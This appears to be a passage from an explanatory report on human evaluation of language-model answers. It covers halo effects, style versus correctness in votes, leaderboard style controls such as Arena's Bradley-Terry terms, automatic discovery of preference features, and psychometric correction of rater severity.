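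Hosking and colleagues also tested whether raters could judge each type of error separately. They sometimes paired a normal answer with one that the same model had written for a different request. Such an answer can be irrelevant but still accurate, like a sound guide to pruning roses given to someone who asked how to unblock a sink. Raters correctly marked these answers down for relevance and did not mark them down for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in them, even though they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

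Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly formed a bad impression of the misplaced answer and then assumed that it contained other errors. For factual errors, raters may instead have read a description of a kettle as a description of the tent in the request, which would make it false. Self-contradiction is harder to explain this way, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request. The halo also seems to have been limited to certain errors. Raters can see a refusal at a glance but have to work to find a factual error, and a general impression can influence their judgment more when they haven't checked. Agreement between raters was 0.94 for refusal but 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

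### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues next varied the style deliberately. They produced 1,500 new outputs, some with a hidden instruction to the model to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Separate groups of crowd raters gave overall scores, checked for errors, and rated the style. Because a change of tone might also change how many errors a model makes, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each set of checkers found a factual error, excluding answers marked as refusals.

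| Hidden instruction | Crowd raters | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use short words and simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use long words and technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd raters found the most factual errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones. Hosking and colleagues found the fewest in the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and about twice as many in the assertive ones. General leniency among the crowd raters could explain why their figures are lower throughout, but not why the order changed. Misrepresentations of the request followed the same pattern. The crowd's figures were 8.5% for the cautious answers and 2.6% for the assertive ones, while the researchers' were 14.6% and 19.3%.

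The experts were the researchers who had proposed the hypothesis, so their figures need some caution. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased, and anyone who reads an answer can tell whether its tone is assertive. They also checked only about 60 answers per instruction before leaving out refusals. Their percentages are consistent with 6 flawed answers out of 48 cautious ones and 14 out of 57 assertive ones. The crowd's drop from 7.1% to 2.2% is based on more answers and does not depend on the experts, but without the experts we couldn't rule out that the assertive answers were more accurate. The method of combining votes may also exaggerate how much the crowd missed. Hosking and colleagues took the majority view of several raters, so one person who looked up a fact and found it wrong could be outvoted by three who had not checked.

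Overall quality correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and at 0.53 with complexity. Different people rated style and quality, so a halo effect within a single rater cannot explain these figures. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of influence is unclear. People may prefer assertive answers, or good answers may come across as assertive. The second explanation is more likely than it first appears, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a cautious answer with a strong argument could score well on that. Assertiveness and quality can also diverge, since the model Command 52B sounded less assertive than Llama 2 at the same level of quality.

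The models in this study are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The raters' difficulty is less likely to have gone away, especially if the errors that remain in newer models are harder to spot.

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) deliberately introduced factual errors into some answers and made others too short or ungrammatical, then had crowd raters, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors were rated more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This considerably improved the language models' judgements, particularly about facts, but did not significantly improve those of crowd raters. One likely reason is that a separate question about accuracy only directs attention to the facts. A model that has the relevant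 knowledge can then use it, but a person who does not know a fact still has to look it up or guess.

### Processing fluency and apparent truth

An answer can also seem truer because it is easy to read. Processing fluency is the psychological term for how easily a person takes in information. In an experiment published in 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read statements to be true more often. A common explanation is that people mistake the feeling of ease for familiarity, and familiar claims are often true.

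Processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text, affects how correct an answer seems. Plain writing is easier to check, but it may also make an answer feel right before anyone has checked it. The table in Answer B shows the working, so a careful rater can see that B adds only one year's interest, but the table may also reassure a less careful rater that the sum was done properly.

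The language instructions in Hosking and colleagues' experiment offer a rough test of whether easy reading makes claims seem truer. If it does, crowd raters should have reported fewer errors in the simple answers than in the complex ones. They reported slightly more (5.1% compared with 4.4%), but the difference was not significant. The researchers themselves found errors in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the complex ones. The crowd therefore reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in simple answers and a quarter as often in complex ones, which is at most weak support for an effect of easy reading. Long words and technical terms may also have led raters to trust the complex answers by making the writer sound knowledgeable, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

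A clarity score would not show whether a rater understood the answer, because a rater can misunderstand an answer that seems clear. It would be better to ask the rater something that requires having followed the answer, such as how B got from £12,720 to 64 payments. The developer could then look only at correctness scores from raters who had understood the answer.

### One criterion per task

A developer can try to keep an overall impression from spreading between questions by giving each question to different people or asking it in a different session. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) tested a version of this in *RankME*, using systems that turn structured data into short texts. They took 100 outputs from each of three systems and had three crowd workers rate each output on three criteria. Informativeness was whether the text gave all the useful information in the data. Naturalness was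 whether a native speaker could have written it. Quality was an overall judgement that explicitly included grammar, fluency and adequacy.

In one setup, workers rated all three criteria in a single task. In the other, each criterion had its own task, and workers rating naturalness did not see the source data. Novikova and colleagues also compared rating formats, including a six-point scale and RankME, in which workers ranked the outputs against each other and scored them relative to a reference text with a fixed score. A text twice as good as the reference would get twice its score. The table shows how the scores correlated.

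| Scores compared | Format | Single task | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | Six-point scale | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Naturalness and quality | RankME | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | Six-point scale | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Informativeness and quality | RankME | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Informativeness and naturalness | Six-point scale | 0.15 | −0.18 |
| Informativeness and naturalness | RankME | 0.09 | −0.08 |

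The first row looks like a halo effect, and the figures for agreement between workers support that reading. In the single task with the six-point scale, workers hardly agreed on naturalness (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement) or quality (0.02), yet their scores for the two criteria correlated at 0.54. If differences between the texts had produced that correlation, the workers should have agreed more. More likely, each worker formed one overall impression of a text and based both scores on it.

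Separate tasks removed this correlation and made the ratings more consistent. With the RankME format, agreement rose from 0.11 to 0.42 for naturalness and from 0.10 to 0.68 for quality. But the correlation between informativeness and quality also rose. Novikova and colleagues suggest this was because workers saw the source data in both tasks. Workers rating overall quality may then have mostly checked whether the text left out any of the data. Quality was supposed to include fluency, but its correlation with naturalness was about zero, so the overall score had apparently stopped reflecting fluency.

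We also can't tell how much of the effect came from giving naturalness its own task and how much came from hiding the data, because the experiment did both at once. Hiding the data makes sense, because a worker who doesn't know what the text should contain can't mark it down for leaving something out. A developer could do the same for style by showing raters an answer without the question, but the raters then couldn't judge whether its level of detail suited the person who asked.

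More specific questions also revealed a difference that a general informativeness score had hidden. When Novikova and colleagues asked workers to tick separate boxes for missing and added information, the systems ranked differently on each.

Putting each question on a separate screen within one session may not be enough to make raters judge qualities separately. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 35 people with teaching experience compare 210 pairs of maths tutoring conversations, one with a human tutor and one with a tutor built on a language model. For each pair, raters judged on four separate screens which tutor was more engaging, more empathetic, more concise and better at guiding the student without giving away the answer. The four sets of judgements still correlated noticeably with each other. The researchers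 say that the cause could be the definitions, the raters' perception or both.

They also compared judgements of conciseness with actual length. The model had a 74% chance of winning on conciseness when its conversation was shorter, but the human tutor had only a 40% chance when theirs was. The raters saw only the first five turns of each conversation, and some of the full conversations ran to as many as 60, so they often couldn't have known which was longer. The difference therefore may not reflect a halo around the preferred tutor.

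### Scores for several qualities at scale

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a much larger project by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. In it, 23,404 participants in the UK and the US each talked to two anonymous models at once, on a topic of their choice. They then named a winner or a tie on five questions. Four covered task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth asked for an overall winner.

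Petrova and colleagues used a factor analysis of a pilot study to choose the four specific questions. Factor analysis looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together and treats each group as reflecting one underlying factor. It can show that people answer two groups of questions differently, but it can't show that their answers about reasoning track the quality of the reasoning. The resulting categories also don't match the ones used here. "Trust, ethics and safety" combines reliability, which is close to correctness, with ethical conduct, which is closer to social acceptability.

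The tie rates are the best evidence that participants did not simply repeat their overall verdict. Only 10% of comparisons ended in a tie for overall winner, compared with 65% for trust, ethics and safety. In at least 55% of comparisons, then, a participant preferred one model overall but rated the two as tied on trust, ethics and safety. Many of these ties probably occurred because ordinary conversations gave participants no reason to judge ethics or safety. The tie rates don't show whether participants in the other 35% of comparisons judged trust separately or followed their overall preference.

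The rankings of models also changed with the question. Grok 3 came second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for both communication style and smoothness. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on every question, which might be a halo effect or might mean that it was the best of the 28 models in every respect. Ranks can also change when two sets of scores are highly correlated, especially in the lower part of the table, where many models were too close to distinguish.

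Few of these participants had any training in rating. For *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) trained an in-house team on written guidelines. Three people scored each of 5,364 answers for completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the input. On a sample of 210 answers, their scores matched those of a more expert team at least 84% of the time on every dimension, and 91% on average.

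Those percentages may overstate how well the raters did, because most answers probably deserved similar scores. If 90% of answers deserve the top mark, a rater who always gives it is right 90% of the time without reading anything. Three raters who each give it to a random 90% of answers will all agree in about 73% of cases. The three trained raters all agreed 81% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged only 0.28 over the six dimensions. It was 0.47 for both helpfulness and completeness, which leaves an average of about 0.19 for the other four, including correctness. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly all scores are the same, so the raters' reliability probably lies between what alpha and the raw percentages suggest. But these results give no sign that trained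 raters agree more easily on correctness than on general helpfulness.

The guidelines' definitions may be part of the problem. They define logical correctness as being factually accurate and addressing the input, so raters would have to mark down an accurate answer to the wrong question. A developer who wants a score for factual accuracy alone has to remove relevance from the definition before blaming raters for mixing the two.

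### Expertise, time and sources

In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the people who checked carefully reported several times as many factual errors as the crowd raters did. Their expertise may explain the difference, but so may the crowd raters' lack of time. The crowd raters were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they received £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a rater had to read the request and two answers and look for every error on the list. Few people could also look up more than a fact or two. Wen and colleagues' raters, who worked under a time limit, also accepted many wrong answers.

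Sources help raters most when they contain the information needed to check the text. In the study by Novikova and colleagues, workers could compare a short text with the data behind it, and their agreement on informativeness was 0.93 even in the single task with the six-point scale. An open web search helps less because the rater must first suspect a particular claim and then find a page that confirms or refutes it.

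Developers can also ask raters to mark the words that are wrong. Hosking and colleagues mention research that trained models on scores for individual spans of text as well as on detailed criteria. A rater who has to point to a false sentence can't report a factual error merely because the whole answer seems poor, as may have happened with the misplaced answers. Another person can also check the marked sentence. Marking spans should reduce false alarms more than missed errors, because a rater who trusts an assertive answer will leave its errors unmarked.

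Detailed questions may also change the overall score. In Hosking and colleagues' experiments, raters who first went through a checklist of errors gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with nearly every kind of error than the scores of people who never saw the checklist. Developers who want raters to take factual errors seriously may welcome this effect. To find out what users prefer when nobody has told them what to look for, developers have to collect overall scores before showing raters the checklist, or collect them from other people.

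## How much do style and correctness each move an overall choice?

When raters give separate scores, their overall impression of an answer can affect all of them, so an analyst may do better to ask only for an overall vote and look for patterns across many votes. If longer answers win more often than the general quality of their models would predict, length is probably part of the reason. Raters also have only one question to answer. But the analyst has to decide which properties of an answer count as style, and estimate their effect from answers that also differ in many other ways.

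### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

A leaderboard ranks language models, so its analysts give each model one hidden score instead of scoring every answer separately. Write b_A and b_B for the scores of the models that wrote answers A and B. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024, introduced "style control" for Arena, which was then called Chatbot Arena. It adds one term to the usual formula:

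P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_A − b_B + g·z)))

Here z lists the differences between the two answers in length, headings, lists and bold text, and g holds a weight for each. The product g·z is the weighted sum of these differences. Analysts fit the scores b and the weights g together so that the predicted chances match the recorded votes as closely as possible. They then rank the models by b alone, which estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and layout.

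Suppose A's model leads by 0.10 in skill, and A's greater length and tidier layout add another 0.25. The total lead of 0.35 gives A a 58.7% chance of winning. If both answers had the same style, A would lead by only 0.10, and its chance would fall to 52.5%.

LMSYS measured each difference in proportion to the size of the two answers:

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

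A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the formula gives 0.02, and for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where it gives 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled the differences so that the weights for different features could be compared. It fitted the model three times, with these weights:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
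|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and layout | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters most. When two models are equally skilled, an answer that is one unit longer on the rescaled measure wins about 56% of the time, while an answer with one more unit of lists wins just under 51% of the time.

The weight for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the model includes length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so if the analyst leaves length out, the weight for lists also reflects the effect of length. The weight for length could be inflated in the same way if longer answers tend to have something else that the analyst has left out, such as a fuller explanation.

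Some models changed rank considerably. The table shows a selection from the overall leaderboard, where models too close to separate share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Layout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
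| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini ranked as high as they did partly because of how they presented their answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose when LMSYS controlled for length, fell when LMSYS controlled for layout, and kept its original rank when LMSYS controlled for both. A feature with a small weight can still change a model's rank a lot if the model uses that feature much more or less than others do, or if many other models have nearly the same score as it.

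On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini dropped from fourth to eleventh. These models are long out of date, but Arena still uses the method.

### Tone and waiting time

The same formula works for any property that someone can measure in both answers. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. To measure tone, they had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive, and instructed it to ignore the subject matter. "Negative" covered answers that were slightly dismissive or mildly critical.

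The weight for length was 0.238, close to its earlier value. The weights for tone were 0.029 for very positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. Emojis made almost no difference. When the researchers removed length and layout from the model, the weight for a very positive tone rose to 0.042, so part of that larger weight came from the length and layout of very positive answers.

The effect looks stronger in simple win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these figures don't control for which model wrote each answer, and a model that writes cheerfully may also be a good model in other ways. Very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time, which is an exception to the general preference for warmth. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest that some users had asked to be insulted, with requests such as "Roast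 me", and preferred a model that did it.

Controlling for tone lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7. Arena had already said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version of Maverick "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a company tunes a model to win votes, controlling for the features it tuned can undo some of the benefit.

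Tone is less clearly a matter of style. A classifier might well label the curt opening of Answer A in the loan example as mildly critical. Controlling for sentiment would then attribute the opening's whole effect on the votes to style, even for raters who thought A had broken a social rule.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) ranks models by the votes of people using Scale's chat application. The application occasionally shows a user two replies to the same message, one from the user's current model and one from another, with both models' names hidden. The user can prefer either reply, or mark both as good or both as bad. Answers that were 2,000 tokens shorter than the other reply won 20% of the time, and answers that were 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time.

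Scale AI's formula has terms for length, loading time and the amount of Markdown (the markup that a chat window turns into headings, lists and bold text). Users watch both replies appear as the models write them, so they can see which is slower, and they tended to prefer that one. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but says that something it did not measure could explain the pattern.

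When Scale controlled for Markdown, length and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale controlled for Markdown alone. Its replies often arrived without Markdown, so users had been comparing unformatted text with formatted text. Adding the other two controls put o3 back in ninth place. A "style-controlled" rank therefore depends on which features the analyst counts as style.

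### How Arena applies the controls now

According to Arena's *FAQ*, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because it is easy to extend with features such as style. Arena publishes leaderboards with and without style control for text, questions about images, web search and documents, but only one version of each leaderboard for web development, image generation and video.

The weights may not carry over from one kind of task to another. LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, found them fairly stable in ordinary text conversations between April and July 2025. But in August 2025 the site made the model without style control the default for search, because style affected votes differently there (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*).

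Arena doesn't seem to have added sentiment control to its published leaderboards. Chen, Chiang and colleagues planned in April 2025 to add it to every category. As of October 2026, the changelog, which starts in July 2025, has no entry for it, and Arena's dataset of past leaderboards has no sentiment-controlled version.

Arena has instead added terms for the circumstances of a vote. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these votes users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias in May 2026. These terms are easier to justify than a term for length, because being on the left doesn't make an answer better.

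### Features that nobody chose in advance

Arena's analysts controlled for length, layout and tone because they suspected that these affected people's choices. The effect of any feature they did not think of remains in the model's score, b, where it can't be distinguished from skill. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that automatically finds features that affect choices.

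Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents each text's vector as a combination of a few features from a larger set. They look for features on which the two answers in a pair consistently differ. Each feature gets a short plain-language description, such as "uses emojis" or "answers directly without clarifying questions". They then estimate which features predict the votes.

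The method distinguishes the preferences that a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If no answer in the dataset refuses a request, the votes contain no information about refusals, however strongly the raters feel about them. Likewise, a dataset in which both answers are nearly always right can't show how much its raters care about errors.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* covers seven datasets, and some preferences reverse between them. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, while the raters behind PRISM and HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, disliked them. An analyst therefore can't estimate the effect of informality from one dataset and subtract it from the ratings in all the others.

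Voters on Arena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. This preference has more to do with social acceptability than with style or correctness. A control for length and layout would leave most of it in b, so a model that declined toxic requests would look less skilled. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the Arena data and report a 37% gain in safety with no loss of general performance.

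Other researchers look for features inside a model instead of in the votes. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used GPT-4o to describe features inside a reward model from the texts that activated them. One feature that rose with human preference responded to structured, analytical content about calculation, programming or mathematics. Another responded to ethical themes such as privacy and respect. The first could reflect careful reasoning, orderly layout or the subject of the question, and its description is too broad to show which.

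*SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten features most relevant to preferences about truthfulness, all from a single layer of Google's Gemma 2 model. Four of them concerned whether a statement was correct. The ten labels include "negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". The second label is ambiguous because the feature could respond to false text or to text that calls something else false, and only the first would help detect an error.

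Correctness is hard to discover from wording. In the loan example, an automatic method could learn that Answer B contains a table and that Answer A opens with "No", but "64 payments" looks no more wrong than "72 payments". The next error may concern a medicine or a date and share no words with this one. Features found in text will therefore tend to describe style, subject and manner more fully than they describe correctness.

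### When length carries substance

All these methods estimate correlations, and a correlation between length and winning doesn't prove that raters like length, because better answers may need more words. LMSYS and Scale AI both acknowledge this problem. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

An invented case shows how a control could remove what raters care about. Suppose raters ignore length. They choose the right answer when only one is right, and otherwise choose at random. Suppose also that a model is right 90% of the time when it writes out its working and 60% of the time when it answers briefly.

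When a long answer is compared with a short one, only the long answer is right in 36% of cases (0.9 × 0.4), and only the short one is right in 6% (0.1 × 0.6). Raters choose at random in the other 58%, so the long answer wins 36% + 29% = 65% of the time. An analyst who has measured length but not correctness will give length a weight of 0.62, the log-odds of a 65% chance of winning.

Now a new model arrives that always writes out its working. It beats brief answers 65% of the time because it is right more often. Style control subtracts 0.62 for length and predicts that the model would win only 50% of the time if style were equal. This removes its whole advantage, even though no rater cared about length. Collecting more votes wouldn't fix the error, since it would only make the estimate of 0.62 more precise.

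This happens because b is one number for each language model, so it can't represent differences in care between a model's answers to different questions. If more careful answers also tend to be longer, the length term includes the effect of those differences.

Scale's control for loading time may remove some real differences in quality. Some Claude models come in two versions, one of which spends extra time "thinking" before it replies. The thinking versions did better on harder prompts. When Scale controlled for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh. Part of that fall may come from correcting for users being impressed by a wait, but part may come from penalising the model for thinking that improved its answers.

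The opposite error is also possible, because b still includes the effects of any style features the analyst did not measure. A model that sounds confident without writing longer answers keeps any votes it gains by sounding confident. The controlled score estimates how often people would choose a model if its answers matched others on a short list of features, so it does not measure correctness.

Some leaderboard readers will also not want style control. LMSYS notes that what counts as a confounder, a feature that distorts the comparison, is partly a matter of interpretation. The uncontrolled ranking is more useful to someone who is choosing a chatbot for colleagues and wants layout to count.

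### Holding correctness fixed by selection

To measure how length or layout affects people's choices, a researcher has to vary that feature while keeping the rest of the answer the same. LMSYS planned randomised trials for this reason. But style is hard to change on its own. When Hosking and colleagues asked models for a more assertive tone, the number of factual errors also changed. Wu and Aji varied correctness instead, by deliberately adding errors to answers.

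Another approach is to select pairs of answers that differ only in the quality of interest. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for creative writing in *Beyond Correctness*. Twenty language models wrote stories, speeches, advertisements and other pieces in 51 categories. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the pieces because they had serious grammatical errors, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored pieces from 0 to 3 for creative quality.

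The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed which piece was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, which they called WritingPreferenceBench. They used it to test whether reward models and model judges pick the piece the annotators preferred.

Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and fourteen model judges averaged 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Ying and colleagues contrast these scores with the 95% that reward models reach on a benchmark of more objective tasks, and conclude that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect errors.

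However, the benchmark removed errors and large differences in length at the same time, so a reward model that had learned only to prefer longer answers would also have dropped to about 50%. Separating the two explanations would require one set of pairs matched only for correctness and another matched only for length. The length matching was also loose, since the lengths of the preferred English pieces varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

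Some results were better than the averages suggest. One of the four reward models agreed with the annotators on 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs, which is very unlikely to be luck. Two of the others have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which may be a copying error. Three further reward models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. The best of them reached 81.8% in English, which Ying and colleagues report as the result for the whole type, but the three models averaged about 65% across the two languages.

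These results measure reward models rather than human raters. The annotators did have preferences when neither piece contained an obvious error, but the selection guaranteed this by dropping pairs on which they disagreed or saw no difference. The benchmark can't show how far such preferences would outweigh an error, because its pairs contain no obvious errors. The reward models may also have learned from people with different tastes, or from votes on practical answers, such as help with a tax form, which don't show what the voter values in a poem.

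### Varying both at once

An experiment that varies correctness and style independently can measure the effect of each and show whether one changes the other. In the loan example, the two answers differed in everything at once. A researcher could instead prepare four versions of a single answer. Two give the right number of payments, 72, and two give 64. In each pair, one version is plain and the other has a polished layout and smoother wording.

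Each rater should see only one of the four versions, chosen at random, so that nobody can find the error by comparing them. Someone who did not write the versions should check that the plain and polished texts make the same claims. A table showing the balance after every payment would fail this check, because it adds information and makes the sum easier to verify. The researcher would then repeat the procedure with many other questions, since one loan calculation can't represent errors in general.

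Suppose the raters score the answers from 1 to 5, with these invented averages:

| | Plain | Polished | Gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Penalty for error | 1.2 | 0.6 | |

Right answers average 3.9 and wrong ones 3.0, a difference of 0.9 points. Polished and plain answers differ by the same amount, also averaging 3.9 and 3.0. These two main effects alone would suggest that raters give equal weight to correctness and style.

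The individual cells show something more worrying. An error costs a plain answer 1.2 points but a polished one only 0.6, so polish halves the penalty. The polished wrong answer scores as high as the plain right one. If c is 1 for a right answer and s is 1 for a polished one, and both are otherwise 0, the averages fit

score = 2.4 + 1.2c + 1.2s − 0.6cs

The last term is called an interaction. It is needed because the two effects do not simply add up.

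Arena's formula has no such term, so it assumes that a given difference in style always adds the same amount to the total lead, whether or not the answers are right. If an analyst subtracted the average benefit of polish, 0.9, from both polished answers, the right one would fall to 3.3, below its plain version, and the wrong one to 2.7, above its plain version. The penalty for an error in a polished answer would still be only 0.6. Style control can therefore remove the average advantage of polish without changing how much polish reduces the penalty for errors.

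An interaction like this may occur because polish stops some raters from noticing the error. If everyone notices it in the plain version and half of the raters notice it in the polished one, the average penalty falls from 1.2 to 0.6. The researcher can test this explanation by asking raters afterwards whether the figure was right, or by having them mark any mistake. Raters may instead notice the error equally often in both versions but forgive it more readily in the polished one. The scale could also be responsible, since an answer that already averages 4.2 out of 5 has little room to gain from polish.

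Interactions take more data to detect than main effects. Suppose 25 raters score each version, and their scores for each version have a standard deviation of one point. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate, would be 0.2 for each main effect and 0.4 for the difference between the two penalties. The researcher would clearly see the two main effects of 0.9 each but could easily miss an interaction of 0.6. With 100 raters per version, the standard errors would halve.

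How much of the vote is due to style and how much to correctness depends on how often answers differ in each respect, so even a perfect experiment could not establish fixed shares. In the invented experiment, half of the answers are wrong and half are polished, and the two main effects account for equal amounts of the variation in scores. If only 5% of answers were wrong in ordinary use, while half were still polished and each cell kept the same average score, style would account for about two and a half times as much of the variation as correctness. Raters would seem to care mostly about style, though their standards had not changed. Everyday conversations may be like this. In Scale's data, reasoning tasks made up only 4.0% of prompts and coding tasks 12.4%, so many votes may have compared answers that differed little in correctness.

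## How is a rater's own bias measured, and what does correcting it leave behind?

Arena's formula has terms for models and style but none for the individual voter, so it treats all voters alike. But a rater's habits can affect scores as much as the outputs do. One rater may never give a 5, while another gives almost nothing else. Examiners have long faced this problem in marking essays, because a student's mark shouldn't depend on who read the essay. Specialists in psychometrics, the measurement of abilities and attitudes, estimate each rater's habits from the scores and then correct for them.

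### Types of rater bias

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two common rater habits. A severe rater scores the same material lower than other raters do. A rater with central tendency stays near the middle of the scale, for instance by using only 3, 4 and 5 out of 7. Raters can also be inconsistent, giving different scores to equally good outputs with no consistent reason. Others are fair in general but favour certain content, such as assertive answers, or judge texts about one group of people more harshly. The table gives invented scores out of 7 for four outputs.

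| Rater | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 (assertive) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Severe | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Central tendency | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Inconsistent | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Favours assertive answers | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4.75 |

The inconsistent rater's average is exactly right, although each of the four scores is a point too high or too low. The severe rater still puts the outputs in the right order, with an average that is a point too low. A rater's habits can also change during a session. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) allows for tiredness, learning, and a tendency to judge each case against the one before it.

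### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual tool for estimating severity is the many-facet Rasch model. It considers two neighbouring scores, c and c+1, and predicts how likely a rater is to give the higher one:

log[P(score c+1) / P(score c)] = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold

The left side is the log odds of the higher score. Zero means that the two scores are equally likely, and a positive number favours the higher one. The right side has four terms:

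- Quality belongs to the output. It is a latent variable, and higher values make high scores more likely.
- Severity belongs to the rater. A positive value lowers the chance of a high score for every output that the rater judges.
- Difficulty belongs to the criterion. Raters may give full marks for fluency more readily than for factual accuracy.
- The threshold belongs to the step between the two scores. A five-point scale has four steps, and the step from 4 to 5 may be harder than the step from 3 to 4.

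Suppose an output has a quality of 1.0, and the difficulty and threshold are zero. For a rater with a severity of +0.5, the log odds of the higher score are 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, a 62% chance. For a rater with a severity of −0.5, the log odds for the same output are 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, an 82% chance.

Correction reverses this calculation. If the strict rater gives the higher score to 62% of one model's outputs and the lenient rater gives it to 62% of another model's, the raw scores are tied. But 62% corresponds to log odds of 0.5, and adding each rater's severity to that gives a quality of 1.0 for the first model and 0.0 for the second.

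The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the rater's severity in place of the opponent's score. When a rater compares two outputs directly, severity cancels, because a strict rater is equally strict with both:

(quality of A − severity) − (quality of B − severity) = quality of A − quality of B

Choosing between two answers therefore avoids the problem of severity. It doesn't remove a preference for particular content, which affects A and B differently.

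Thresholds can represent central tendency. When a rater uses a three-point scale to score an output of quality zero, with severity and difficulty also zero, the chance of the middle score is 58% if the rater's two thresholds are −1 and +1. That chance rises to 79% if the thresholds are −2 and +2, because the output would have to be much worse to get the bottom score and much better to get the top one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimate separate thresholds for each rater and use the standard deviation of those thresholds as an index of central tendency.

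### Fitting the model and linking the raters

Software fits the model by finding the values of its terms that make the recorded scores most probable. One method, joint maximum likelihood, estimates every output's quality at the same time as the other terms. Another, marginal maximum likelihood, treats the qualities as draws from a distribution and estimates the other terms first.

As in the Bradley-Terry model, the scores don't determine where zero is, because adding 1 to every output's quality and to every rater's severity changes no prediction. Analysts have to choose a zero, usually by making the severities average zero or by setting one reference rater's severity to zero. A severity of +0.5 therefore means that a rater is half a unit stricter than the average rater in the same data, or than the reference rater, not that the rater was stricter than the output deserved.

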